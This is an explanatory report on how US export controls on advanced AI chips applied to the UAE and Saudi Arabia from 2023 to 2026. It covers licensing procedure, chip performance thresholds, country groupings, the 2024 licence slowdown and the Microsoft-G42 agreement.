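# How Biden-era AI chip export controls treated the UAE and Saudi Arabia, 2023 to 2025

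## The chips, the licensing system and the Gulf buyers

Between 2023 and January 2025 the administration of US President Joe Biden required exporters to obtain a government licence before sending advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, which are the main processors in AI data centres, and training a large AI model takes thousands of them. The administration first imposed such controls on China in October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to more countries, including the two Gulf states, although both were security partners that bought American weapons. In January 2025 it issued a rule that added a national cap on the chips each could buy under licence. Companies had until May 2025 to comply, but two days before that deadline the Trump administration announced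 that it would not enforce the rule, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

Both Gulf governments wanted to host very large AI data centres. They had state wealth to pay for the buildings and cheap energy to run them, but neither country could make the chips. In the UAE the main buyer was G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group with past links to Chinese companies. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser, and its subsidiary Core42 runs its cloud-computing business. Saudi demand was more spread out, coming from the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the government's AI agency; King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a research university with its own supercomputers; and companies of the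 Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. American cloud companies also needed licences for chips going to their own Gulf data centres, because the requirement depended on the chips' destination.

### How an export licence works

An export licence permits its holder to send specified goods to specified parties for a specified use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power over such exports and directs him to exercise it mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a list of sensitive goods called the Commerce Control List. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item's entry on that list, the destination, the recipient and the use.

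The regulations cover more than goods shipped from the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, but they use American technology and tools, which gives the United States jurisdiction under the foreign direct product rule. The regulations also cover a later resale to another country ("reexport") and a handover within the first one ("transfer (in-country)"). A Saudi university with licensed chips, for example, could not pass them on to a Saudi company without US authorization.

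For a direct export, the seller rather than the buyer applies for the licence, holds it and is responsible for its use, so the applicant in a typical Gulf sale would be a chip company, a server maker or an American cloud provider. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the procedure in *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a part of the EAR whose time limits date from 1996. BIS has nine days after it registers an application to ask for missing information, decide the case itself or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may each review any application they choose. Defense and State have the more obvious interest in AI chips, because the chips are formally controlled for "regional stability", which the procedure lists as a concern of both departments. Energy concentrates on nuclear proliferation.

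Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law. If a department doesn't respond in time, BIS assumes it has no objection.

If departments disagree about an application, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A department that objects to the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days. Departments then have another five days to appeal to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, which also has 11 days to decide. A department that loses there has five days to appeal to the president. The regulation sets a 90-day limit for resolving an application or putting it before the president.

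An application can stay open past ninety days without anyone missing a deadline, though. The clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant's answers, and it can stop while American officials check a buyer's identity and reliability or seek assurances from the buyer's government about how it will use the goods. It can also stop for talks with other governments where an existing arrangement requires them. A large order from a state-linked buyer could easily involve several of these pauses at once, so its review could take much longer than three months.

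BIS reviews licence applications under a stated policy. A presumption of approval means the applicant should get the licence unless officials find a reason to refuse it. A presumption of denial reverses that, and case-by-case review favours neither outcome. If BIS intends to deny a licence, it must tell the applicant, who has 20 days to respond and can appeal once the denial is final.

An approved licence caps the quantity and dollar value of the exports, normally lasts four years, and covers only the parties and end use in the application. Departments can attach conditions, such as a duty to report, and the exporter must pass these on in writing to the parties they bind. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and can order back a shipment in transit.

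Much of the bargaining between departments ends up in the licence conditions, and BIS has not always kept the other departments informed. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*, summarised a GAO report that urged BIS to consult the reviewing departments before changing licence conditions and to give them all the relevant information. Export Compliance Daily covered the same report in June 2025 in *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says*. That was after the Biden period, so the coverage is evidence about the licensing system in general, not about any Gulf order.

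The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *License Exceptions* defines a licence exception as a standing authorisation to export, under stated conditions, an item that would otherwise require a licence. An exporter who meets the conditions can ship without an individual application, though sometimes only after notifying BIS. In October 2023 BIS created such an exception for certain advanced chips, but it excluded the most powerful class of data-centre chips, which the Gulf buyers wanted.

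The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them goods that might otherwise need none, and BIS often reviews applications under a presumption of denial. Washington can therefore restrict one company without changing the rules for its home country. The chip controls on the Gulf, by contrast, applied by location, so even a buyer with a clean record needed a licence.

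### Which chips count

The measure at the centre of all this is entry 3A090.a of the control list. BIS gave it its present form in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip falls under 3A090.a if it meets either of two tests:

- a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

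TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. AI models run mainly on one operation, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. BIS takes the chip's peak rate for that operation, in trillions per second, and calls it MacTOPS. Then:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Manufacturers' datasheets already include that doubling, so the score is the advertised speed times the bit length, which is the size of the input numbers. A chip can usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so without the bit-length factor a manufacturer could change the score by quoting a different format. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Both come to 4,800, exactly the threshold.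 If the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

The H100, the Nvidia chip that became the common unit for discussing these controls, is well above that line. NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the faster of its two main versions. That figure carries an asterisk. It assumes "sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation, and a rounder datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) puts performance without sparsity at half the starred numbers. BIS counts only the figure without sparsity, so:

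3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second

1,979 × 8 bits = a TPP of 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same result (1,979 ÷ 2 × 16). One H100 therefore has about 3.3 times the TPP at which a chip becomes controlled. The slower version, which plugs into an ordinary server slot, still has a TPP of 12,104.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. This second test covers less powerful chips that have high performance for their size. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 comes under 3A090.a only if its counted area is about 270 square millimetres or less. Weaker data-centre chips can still come under a neighbouring entry, 3A090.b, which has lower thresholds. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt from both entries unless their TPP is 4,800 or more.

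Buyers rarely order loose chips, so a companion entry, 4A090.a, covers computers and components that contain even one 3A090.a chip. A standard Nvidia server holds eight H100s, with a combined TPP of about 127,000. Regulators can add up TPP across a server, a building or a country, which made it possible to write a national limit as a single number. Dividing a total by roughly 15,800, the TPP of one H100, converts it to "H100 equivalents". TPP doesn't measure memory or networking, which both matter a good deal for training, so two clusters with the same TPP may not be equally useful.

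### Where each country stood

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group A contains favoured partners, and those in columns A:5 and A:6 can qualify for certain licence exceptions. Group D contains countries that raise concerns, with one column for each concern: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). A country can be in several columns and in both groups. The 1 January 2024 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) shows how four countries were classified at the end of 2023.

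| Country | Columns of concern | Favoured columns |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | D:3, D:4 | none |
| Saudi Arabia | D:3, D:4 | none |
| Israel | D:2, D:3, D:4 | A:6 |
| China | D:1, D:3, D:4, D:5 | none |

Israel had more marks of concern than the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but it also had a favoured status that they lacked, which mattered when the October 2023 rule used the groups to decide which destinations needed a licence. Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar had the same two marks as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so those two were not singled out in the table.

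None of these columns concerned AI. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS explained that D:4 had, for example, prevented exporters from using the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile-technology controls at an Emirati defence fair. That restriction concerned weapons, but the chip controls used the same country list. The same document, which took effect on 10 July 2026, moved the UAE out of D:3 and D:4 and into A:5. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), called A:5 the group with the most favourable access to licence exceptions. The change did not apply to Saudi Arabia.

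Much of the public debate called the UAE and Saudi Arabia "Tier 2" countries. The label applies to the country groups in the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. The passage where BIS introduces these groups doesn't use the word "tier". It lists 18 low-risk destinations besides the United States, then the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and finally "all other destinations". Law firms supplied the shorthand within days or weeks. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) described a "three-tier system", and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* referred to "Tier 1 countries". The numbering can confuse readers of the rule, because the group known as Tier 2 comes third in BIS's order.

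Tier 2 was also a very large group that included Israel, Poland, Switzerland and India, so the label doesn't show that the rule singled out the Gulf. BIS itself adopted the tier language under the next administration. The research company Kharon quoted it as complaining in May 2025 that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

The word "tier" does appear elsewhere in the EAR, in an older licence exception for computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security places Israel, Saudi Arabia and the UAE on that exception's "Tier 3" list, which is unrelated to the tiers of 2025.

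### The controls on China and the measures that followed

The controls of October 2022 were aimed at China. They required a licence to send advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment to China or to certain parties on the Entity List. BIS argued that China could use such chips to modernise its military, to design and test weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to run mass surveillance. It held that even small numbers of chips could help a hostile military or intelligence service. By the time of the diffusion rule its concern had widened to the large quantities needed to train the most advanced AI models, wherever in the world someone installed them. These are the main measures in between, with the dates BIS gives:

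- 7 October 2022: first controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China (published 13 October).
- 25 October 2023: revised chip thresholds and a longer list of destinations (in effect from 17 November).
- 4 April 2024: clarifications to the 2023 controls.
- 2 October 2024: validated end-user status for data centres.
- 2 December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory and further chipmaking equipment (published 5 December).
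- 15 January 2025: the diffusion rule (in effect from 13 January, with compliance due from 15 May).

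## How the 2023 rule brought both countries under licence

The first public sign that the chip controls had reached the Middle East was an Nvidia quarterly filing dated 28 August 2023. Nvidia told investors that, during the quarter that ended on 30 July, the US government had informed it of "an additional licensing requirement for a subset of A100 and H100 products", a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips*. (The A100 is the H100's predecessor.) The requirement applied to certain customers and regions, including Middle Eastern countries that Nvidia did not name.

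The filing therefore doesn't show that the UAE or Saudi Arabia was affected that summer, although the rule that followed in October makes it likely. Nvidia also gave no reason for the restriction, according to Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries*. A year earlier, it had reported that the government was restricting sales to China because the chips might reach a Chinese military user. Nvidia didn't link the new restriction to that risk, though it was natural to suspect a connection.

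Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main American rival, got a similar letter, but the evidence for this is weaker. TechCentral's source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter, not a company filing. The same person said the letter did not materially affect AMD's revenue.

Nvidia also played down the cost, telling reporters that the requirement did not affect "a meaningful portion of our revenue". Its accounts do not show how much the Gulf was buying. As Arab News noted, Nvidia sold $13.5 billion of products that quarter, and all countries other than the United States, China and Taiwan made up 13.9 per cent of that, or about $1.9 billion. Direct sales to the Middle East were part of the $1.9 billion, and additional chips probably reached the region inside servers that other companies sold.

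BIS uses letters of this kind to impose a licence requirement quickly and without publishing anything, but each letter binds only the company that receives it. A server maker without a letter could in principle go on selling the same chips to the same buyer. A regulation closes that gap because it binds every exporter.

### The tests in the October rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule in October 2023 as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before it considers public comments. The 43 comments that BIS answered in the rule were about the 2022 controls on China. Exporters who objected to the longer list of countries had until 18 December to comment, a month after the licence requirement took effect.

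To find out whether a sale needed a licence, an exporter first checked the chip. The H100 was far above the 3A090.a threshold, and the rule also covered servers containing it. The rule set no minimum quantity, so even a single H100 needed a licence.

Weaker chips had an easier route. Entry 3A090.b covers two sets of data-centre chips:

- those with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and a performance density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92
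- those with a TPP of at least 1,600, and a performance density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

Exporters could send these weaker chips to the Gulf under a new licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exception also covered chips with a performance score above 4,800 that the maker had neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as the most powerful gaming cards. Despite the exception's name, BIS required advance notice only for exports to arms-embargoed countries and Macau. A sale to a civilian buyer in Dubai or Jeddah required little more than a written purchase order. But the exception excluded military users everywhere, so exports to the Emirati and Saudi armed forces would have needed a licence even for weaker chips.

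Next came the destination. The test combines the country groups described earlier:

Licence needed = (D:1 or D:4 or D:5) and not (A:5 or A:6)

The test did not use D:3, so the UAE and Saudi Arabia were covered only because they were in D:4. Israel was also in D:4 but was excluded because it was in A:6. The licence requirement listed groups rather than countries, and the members of each group were in a table elsewhere in the regulations. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to the same destinations, so a chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Abu Dhabi also needed an American licence.

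A separate provision dealt with Chinese companies abroad. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere the destination test did not cover if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider that sets up servers in another country to continue training its models. This headquarters test added nothing in the UAE or Saudi Arabia, where the chips already needed a licence whoever the buyer was.

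The headquarters test did not apply to Gulf companies operating abroad. An Emirati company could order H100s for a data centre in France without a licence, because France was a favoured partner and the UAE was not in D:5. BIS was not sure how exporters should establish where a buyer had its headquarters, so it asked for comments on the definition and on whether exporters could get the information they needed about foreign companies.

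BIS made one allowance for supply chains, a temporary general licence that ran to the end of 2025. It let companies assemble, test or distribute controlled chips in the listed countries if the chips were for use elsewhere. A distributor in Dubai qualified only if it and its ultimate parent were headquartered outside the listed countries. The licence therefore did not help Emirati resellers or anyone equipping a Gulf data centre.

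By November Nvidia expected sales to fall significantly in China and the other affected destinations, which had supplied about a quarter of its data-centre revenue, but it expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for the loss (Fortune, 2023). It gave no separate figure for the Gulf. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the rules required licences for some chips and advance notice for others when shipping to China and some Middle Eastern countries. Under the text of the exception, the advance notice can't have applied to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, since neither is under a US arms embargo.

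### Whether a missile list could stand in for AI risk

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had lengthened the list of countries to obstruct "diversion channels through third countries", especially those with business and research links to China in AI. It cited public reporting it considered credible that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and were using and running data centres outside China. BIS attributed the licence requirement itself to concern about diversion from the added destinations to China and Macau, and none of these passages mentions a Gulf country.

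BIS was open about the origin of the list, and the other effects of D:4 show that its purpose is to limit the spread of missile technology. According to the Federal Register document that later removed the UAE from D:4, the column places extra controls on goods meant for missiles, rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, and on Americans who support such projects. It does not measure a country's AI industry or its dealings with Chinese laboratories.

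Using D:4, the missile list, still had some advantages. Exporters already checked their sales against the country groups, so BIS could bring the requirement into force within weeks. BIS also avoided naming countries one by one, which would have prompted each government to ask why it was on the list. The missile list happened to include the UAE, where diversion was a practical worry. Even when it eased controls on the UAE in 2026, BIS wrote of the need to stop illicit procurement networks from exploiting the country's transport links, and mentioned that it keeps an export control officer there. The case for Saudi Arabia has to rest more on the kingdom's ties to Chinese technology companies and universities, which are not a basis for inclusion in D:4.

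The 2023 list did worse with the countries it left out. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added licence requirements for five of them: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes them as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Under the 2023 rule a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy any number of H100s without a licence, while a Kuwaiti university needed a licence for a single chip. The headquarters test covered Chinese-owned buyers in Malaysia, but a front company would try to hide its Chinese ownership.

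BIS's later treatment of the UAE also counts against using D:4, the missile list, as a proxy for the risk of AI chip diversion. BIS took the UAE off the list but still required chip licences for most Emirati buyers, which it would have had no reason to do if D:4 had measured that risk well. D:4 was defensible as a quick way to get officials to review Gulf orders, mainly because BIS also promised to approve most applications from such countries. But it ranked countries poorly by risk, and the risky countries it missed look like a bigger problem than the low-risk ones it included.

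### Two orders under the rule

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security committed to reviewing licence applications for destinations outside D:5 and Macau on "a presumption of approval basis". However, applications faced a presumption of denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

Suppose that in December 2023 a company in Abu Dhabi, with Emirati owners, orders 1,000 H100s in 125 servers of eight chips each.

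1. The chips come under 3A090.a and the servers under 4A090.a.
2. The UAE is in D:4 and in neither A:5 nor A:6, so the exporter needs a licence.
3. The Notified Advanced Computing exception is not available, because Nvidia designed the H100 for data centres.
4. The buyer has no parent in China or another D:5 country, so officials start from a presumption of approval.

Under the rule's wording, a minority Chinese shareholder would not change the outcome of the fourth step, because a minority holding does not make a company the ultimate parent. Chinese customers would not change it either. Officials could still treat either as a reason to overcome the presumption or to attach conditions to the licence. The presumption also did not require officials to decide faster, and they were slow to decide many of the large Gulf applications that followed.

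If the Riyadh subsidiary of a company based in Shenzhen places the same order, the exporter again needs a licence because Saudi Arabia is in D:4 and in no favoured column, not because of the headquarters test. The Shenzhen parent affects only the licence review, where it changes the presumption of approval to a presumption of denial.

An Israeli company in Tel Aviv could buy the servers freely, because the destination test does not apply to Israel. A Chinese company's subsidiary there would need a licence, because the headquarters test does apply. BIS reviewed applications from such subsidiaries under a different section of the regulations. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* records that BIS revised the review policy in that section through corrections that took effect on 4 April 2024.

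| Buyer of H100s, December 2023 | Licence needed? | Starting point for review |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati company in Abu Dhabi | Yes, because of the destination | Approval |
| Chinese subsidiary in Riyadh | Yes, because of the destination | Denial |
| Emirati company's data centre in France | No | None |
| Israeli company in Tel Aviv | No | None |
| Chinese subsidiary in Tel Aviv | Yes, because of the headquarters | Separate policy, revised in April 2024 |

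### What BIS went on enforcing after May 2025

The diffusion rule of January 2025 replaced the country list for the most powerful chips with a worldwide licence requirement. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left the worldwide wording in the regulations. According to a July 2026 Federal Register document, BIS enforced that wording only as far as the 2023 rule had gone: for D:1, D:4 and D:5 destinations that were not favoured partners, and for companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. Gulf buyers therefore still needed licences. But for about eighteen months, the limits of the requirement depended on what BIS said it would enforce and differed from the text of the regulations.

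Some exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. For the strongest chips, the diffusion rule had moved the test into a new worldwide provision, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might have dropped that whole provision. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, explains that the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies predated the diffusion rule and still applied. BIS also allowed legitimate data-centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice".

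On 17 June the Bureau of Industry and Security added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also applied to servers and other products containing the chips. This mattered most for Chinese-owned companies in countries outside the D groups, whereas a Chinese subsidiary in Riyadh had needed a licence throughout.

### How the UAE and Saudi Arabia parted

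On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5. Either change alone would have ended the chip licence requirement under the 2023 test, but BIS kept the requirement in place. It stated in the Federal Register that it would keep enforcing the requirement for 3A090.a chips, and for servers containing them, going to or within the UAE. It also rewrote the provision on the weaker 3A090.b chips to name the UAE alongside the D groups.

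BIS then exempted a list of buyers:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or the government's contractors and grant recipients
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Elon Musk's xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

The exemption applies only if the ultimate recipient and every end user are on the list. G42 can't use its own approval to take delivery for an unlisted Emirati company. The separate controls on prohibited end uses and end users still apply after approval.

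Under a note to the list, the approval of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS adds that the two companies must apply for a new authorisation if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, but doesn't specify whether that means moving their headquarters, changing their owners or something else. Their approval covers only chips and servers, whereas the other listed buyers, which are government agencies and American companies, can also receive a range of military and dual-use goods under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization.

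Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which can review any ordinary licence application, have no named role in the decision. BIS also said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Most private and state-owned Emirati companies are still subject to the 2023 licence requirement for every H100.

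The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) explains the change by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 military operation against Iran. It also cites Emirati commitments to invest in American data centres and to prevent the diversion of sensitive technology. Only the commitment on diversion addresses the risk that BIS gave as its reason in 2023. The United States had granted the UAE Major Defense Partner status in September 2024, under Biden, while Gulf buyers still needed chip licences. By 2026, Washington gave the partnership more weight. Emirati armed forces, which in 2023 could not have used the exception for weaker chips, could now receive the strongest ones without a licence.

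The July rule changed only the UAE's entries, so Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment. The kingdom was in D:4 with no favoured column at the start of 2024. In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule and restored the earlier licence requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). From these rules, one can infer fairly confidently that in late 2026 an exporter still needs a licence for every H100 sent to Saudi Arabia, whoever the buyer is, unless BIS has moved the country in a separate action.

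Since July 2026, Microsoft has been able to receive H100s at its own data centre in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but shipping them to Riyadh would require one.

| Buyer of H100s after 10 July 2026 | Delivery in the UAE | Delivery in Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own government agencies | No licence | Licence |
| G42 or Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | Licence |
| Microsoft or another listed US company | No licence | Licence |
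| Other local companies | Licence | Licence |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence | Licence |

If BIS lets the approval of G42 and Core42 lapse in April 2027, the largest Emirati buyer will need licences again, and the exemption will cover only the UAE's government agencies and American companies.

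## How licences for Gulf buyers were slowed in 2024

Under the October 2023 rule, officials were supposed to presume approval when a Gulf company with no Chinese parent ordered advanced AI chips. By the spring of 2024, they were leaving many of the biggest orders undecided. On 30 May, Bloomberg reported that officials had slowed licences for large shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the national security risks of AI development in the region.

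Almost all the details in the story came from people Bloomberg did not name. Some said officials had delayed or not answered licence applications over the previous several weeks. One said this had happened with sales to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The sources did not know how long the review would take and said officials had no firm definition of a "large" shipment. Sellers therefore could not tell whether splitting or shrinking an order would help.

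The Commerce Department neither confirmed nor denied on the record that it had slowed licences for Gulf buyers. It called national security its highest priority and said it did "extensive due diligence through an interagency process" on exports of the most advanced technology to any country. It also said it was committed to working with its partners in the Middle East.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources were probably right about the slowdown. Semafor's *US closer to green lighting Nvidia chips for Saudi Arabia* (2024) also reported that the United States had curtailed Nvidia shipments to Saudi Arabia earlier that year. Thea Kendler, who led export administration at Commerce, had visited the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait in May for talks that included chip controls. But Bloomberg's story does not show that officials took longer than the 90 days the regulations allow, because it reported a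 delay of several weeks and did not give the dates when the sellers had applied.

### Why officials might delay rather than refuse

BIS would have had to overcome its own presumption of approval to refuse a large Emirati order, and it might then have faced an appeal. While an application is undecided, the seller has no decision to appeal and no list of objections to answer, and the US government avoids formally turning down a security partner.

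The delay also gave the departments time to agree. According to Bloomberg's sources, it was meant to give the US government time to develop a comprehensive strategy for advanced chips overseas. Until then, each big licence could set a precedent that officials at the Defense or State Department might later regret.

Third, the government used delay to bargain. Some of the sources said it was negotiating over who would manage and secure the data centres where customers train AI models. BIS can revoke a licence later, but it has the most leverage before the chips ship. A buyer with a half-finished data centre and no chips has good reason to accept an American operator or a stricter list of permitted customers.

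The regulations limit this tactic, because a department can't hold up a licence just by staying silent. Officials can pause the review deadline only in specified circumstances, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of American exporters by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. But asking the applicant a question is enough to pause it, and officials decide what to ask.

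No public figures show how long applications for Gulf chip exports took. BIS took an average of 38 days per licence in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. It processed nearly 38,000 applications that year and approved 85 per cent. The average covers every kind of controlled product, and the fiscal year ended before the October rule. In the first half of 2025, under President Donald Trump, licences for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days, according to industry data cited in the same article. If close allies waited that long, a slow decision on a Gulf order isn't good evidence of hostility to the Gulf.

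### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

The best-documented case is Microsoft's. On 15 April 2024, six weeks before the Bloomberg story, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, would join G42's board, and G42 would move its data platform and other important systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

Microsoft and G42 also signed a contract called the "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which they developed in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. According to Microsoft (2025), it commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards in areas such as physical security, cybersecurity, technology transfer and checks on customers. Reuters reported in *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (Free Malaysia Today, 2024) that the two governments had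 no direct agreement on transferring the technology.

Microsoft executives described some of the terms to Reuters. G42 had to find out who was using Microsoft's technology and stop Chinese firms from training AI systems with it. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize G42's assets in many countries, without relying on Emirati courts. But the agreement left enforcement to Microsoft, which had just invested $1.5 billion in G42 and wanted the partnership to succeed. The US government itself could apply pressure through export licences.

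Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said on the day the April deal was announced that it did not authorise any transfer of AI models or chips. In May, however, Smith told Reuters that a second phase could involve both advanced chips and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. He gave no firm timetable. Nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running, and Smith thought promising methods were at least a year away. As an alternative, Microsoft had considered a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data centre with restricted access. Some of the delay may therefore have been due to an unsolved security problem.

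Accounts differ on the Biden administration's role in Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the UAE-based AI company G42. The New York Times described the deal as "largely orchestrated" by the administration, according to GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*. The Financial Times reported that it "required negotiation" with the administration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024). The SiliconANGLE article also cited a Bloomberg report that G42 had reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to reduce its presence in China.

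A Republican staffer on the House Foreign Affairs Committee told Politico that Commerce had described Microsoft's deal with the Emirati company G42 as purely commercial, while Microsoft had called it Raimondo's "brainchild" (*Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress*, 2024). An unnamed senior official told Politico that the White House had encouraged several American companies to explore opportunities in the UAE but did not vet the terms of particular deals.

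These accounts are mostly compatible. Officials pressed for an American company to replace G42's Chinese suppliers but did not formally promise any chips. The staffer feared that Raimondo had privately promised G42 its licences, but another unnamed staffer, at Commerce, called this "incorrect". Smith described the arrangements for Raimondo's approval as "informal".

### Questions from Congress

In January 2024, before the investment, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked Commerce to investigate G42 over suspected ties to blacklisted Chinese entities, according to the Washington Institute's *G42 and China-UAE-US Triangle*. White House officials had reportedly raised concerns about the company with Sheikh Tahnoon in June 2023.

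The second phase caused more alarm than the investment. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Politico that he would use the Export Control Reform Act to review every licence Commerce granted under the deal. Marco Rubio, then the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Commerce was pushing companies into deals that might endanger national security. But the committee's Democratic chairman, Mark Warner, supported such deals if they protected the most valuable American technology, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat on the House China committee, had "complete confidence" in the administration's checks.

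In July McCaul and John Moolenaar, the China committee's chairman, wrote to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Their letter appears in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Moolenaar Underscore Potential Risks, Request Intelligence Briefing*. They asked for an official assessment from the National Intelligence Council of G42's ties to the Chinese state, and wanted to see the results before any technology, services or research went to the company. They accepted that Microsoft would restrict sensitive transfers in the first phase, but wanted much stronger safeguards for the second. They also asked for a general framework for when and with whom the United States would share chips and model weights.

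House staff travelled to the UAE the same month. A spokesperson for the China committee said the Emirati ambassador had "personally intervened" to stop them from meeting G42 and Emirati officials, according to *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*, WebJosh's copy of a Reuters report. The spokesperson said the refusal had increased the committee's concerns.

Congressional pressure may have changed Microsoft's deal with G42. NBC DFW cited a Politico report that Microsoft now planned to lease AI products to G42 instead of transferring chips and other sensitive technology. If Microsoft kept control of the hardware, officials could make an American company responsible for security. Bloomberg's sources said officials were negotiating for something similar.

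### The licence and the chips

Axios reported on 7 December 2024, citing two sources, that the US government had approved the export of chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE (*Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*). A third source dated the approval to September, about four months after the slowdown became public. That same month, Biden received the UAE's president in Washington and the two governments concluded an agreement on AI cooperation. The visit may have hastened the decision, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Microsoft and Commerce declined to comment.

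According to the sources, the licence required Microsoft to keep several groups of people out of the facility:

- personnel from countries under a US arms embargo (the D:5 group, which includes China)
- anyone on the Entity List or under Treasury sanctions
- people physically in China, the Chinese government, and employees of any organisation with its headquarters there.

It also prohibited using the chips to train models for people from D:5 countries. These conditions went well beyond whether a buyer had a Chinese parent company, since they also covered who could enter the building.

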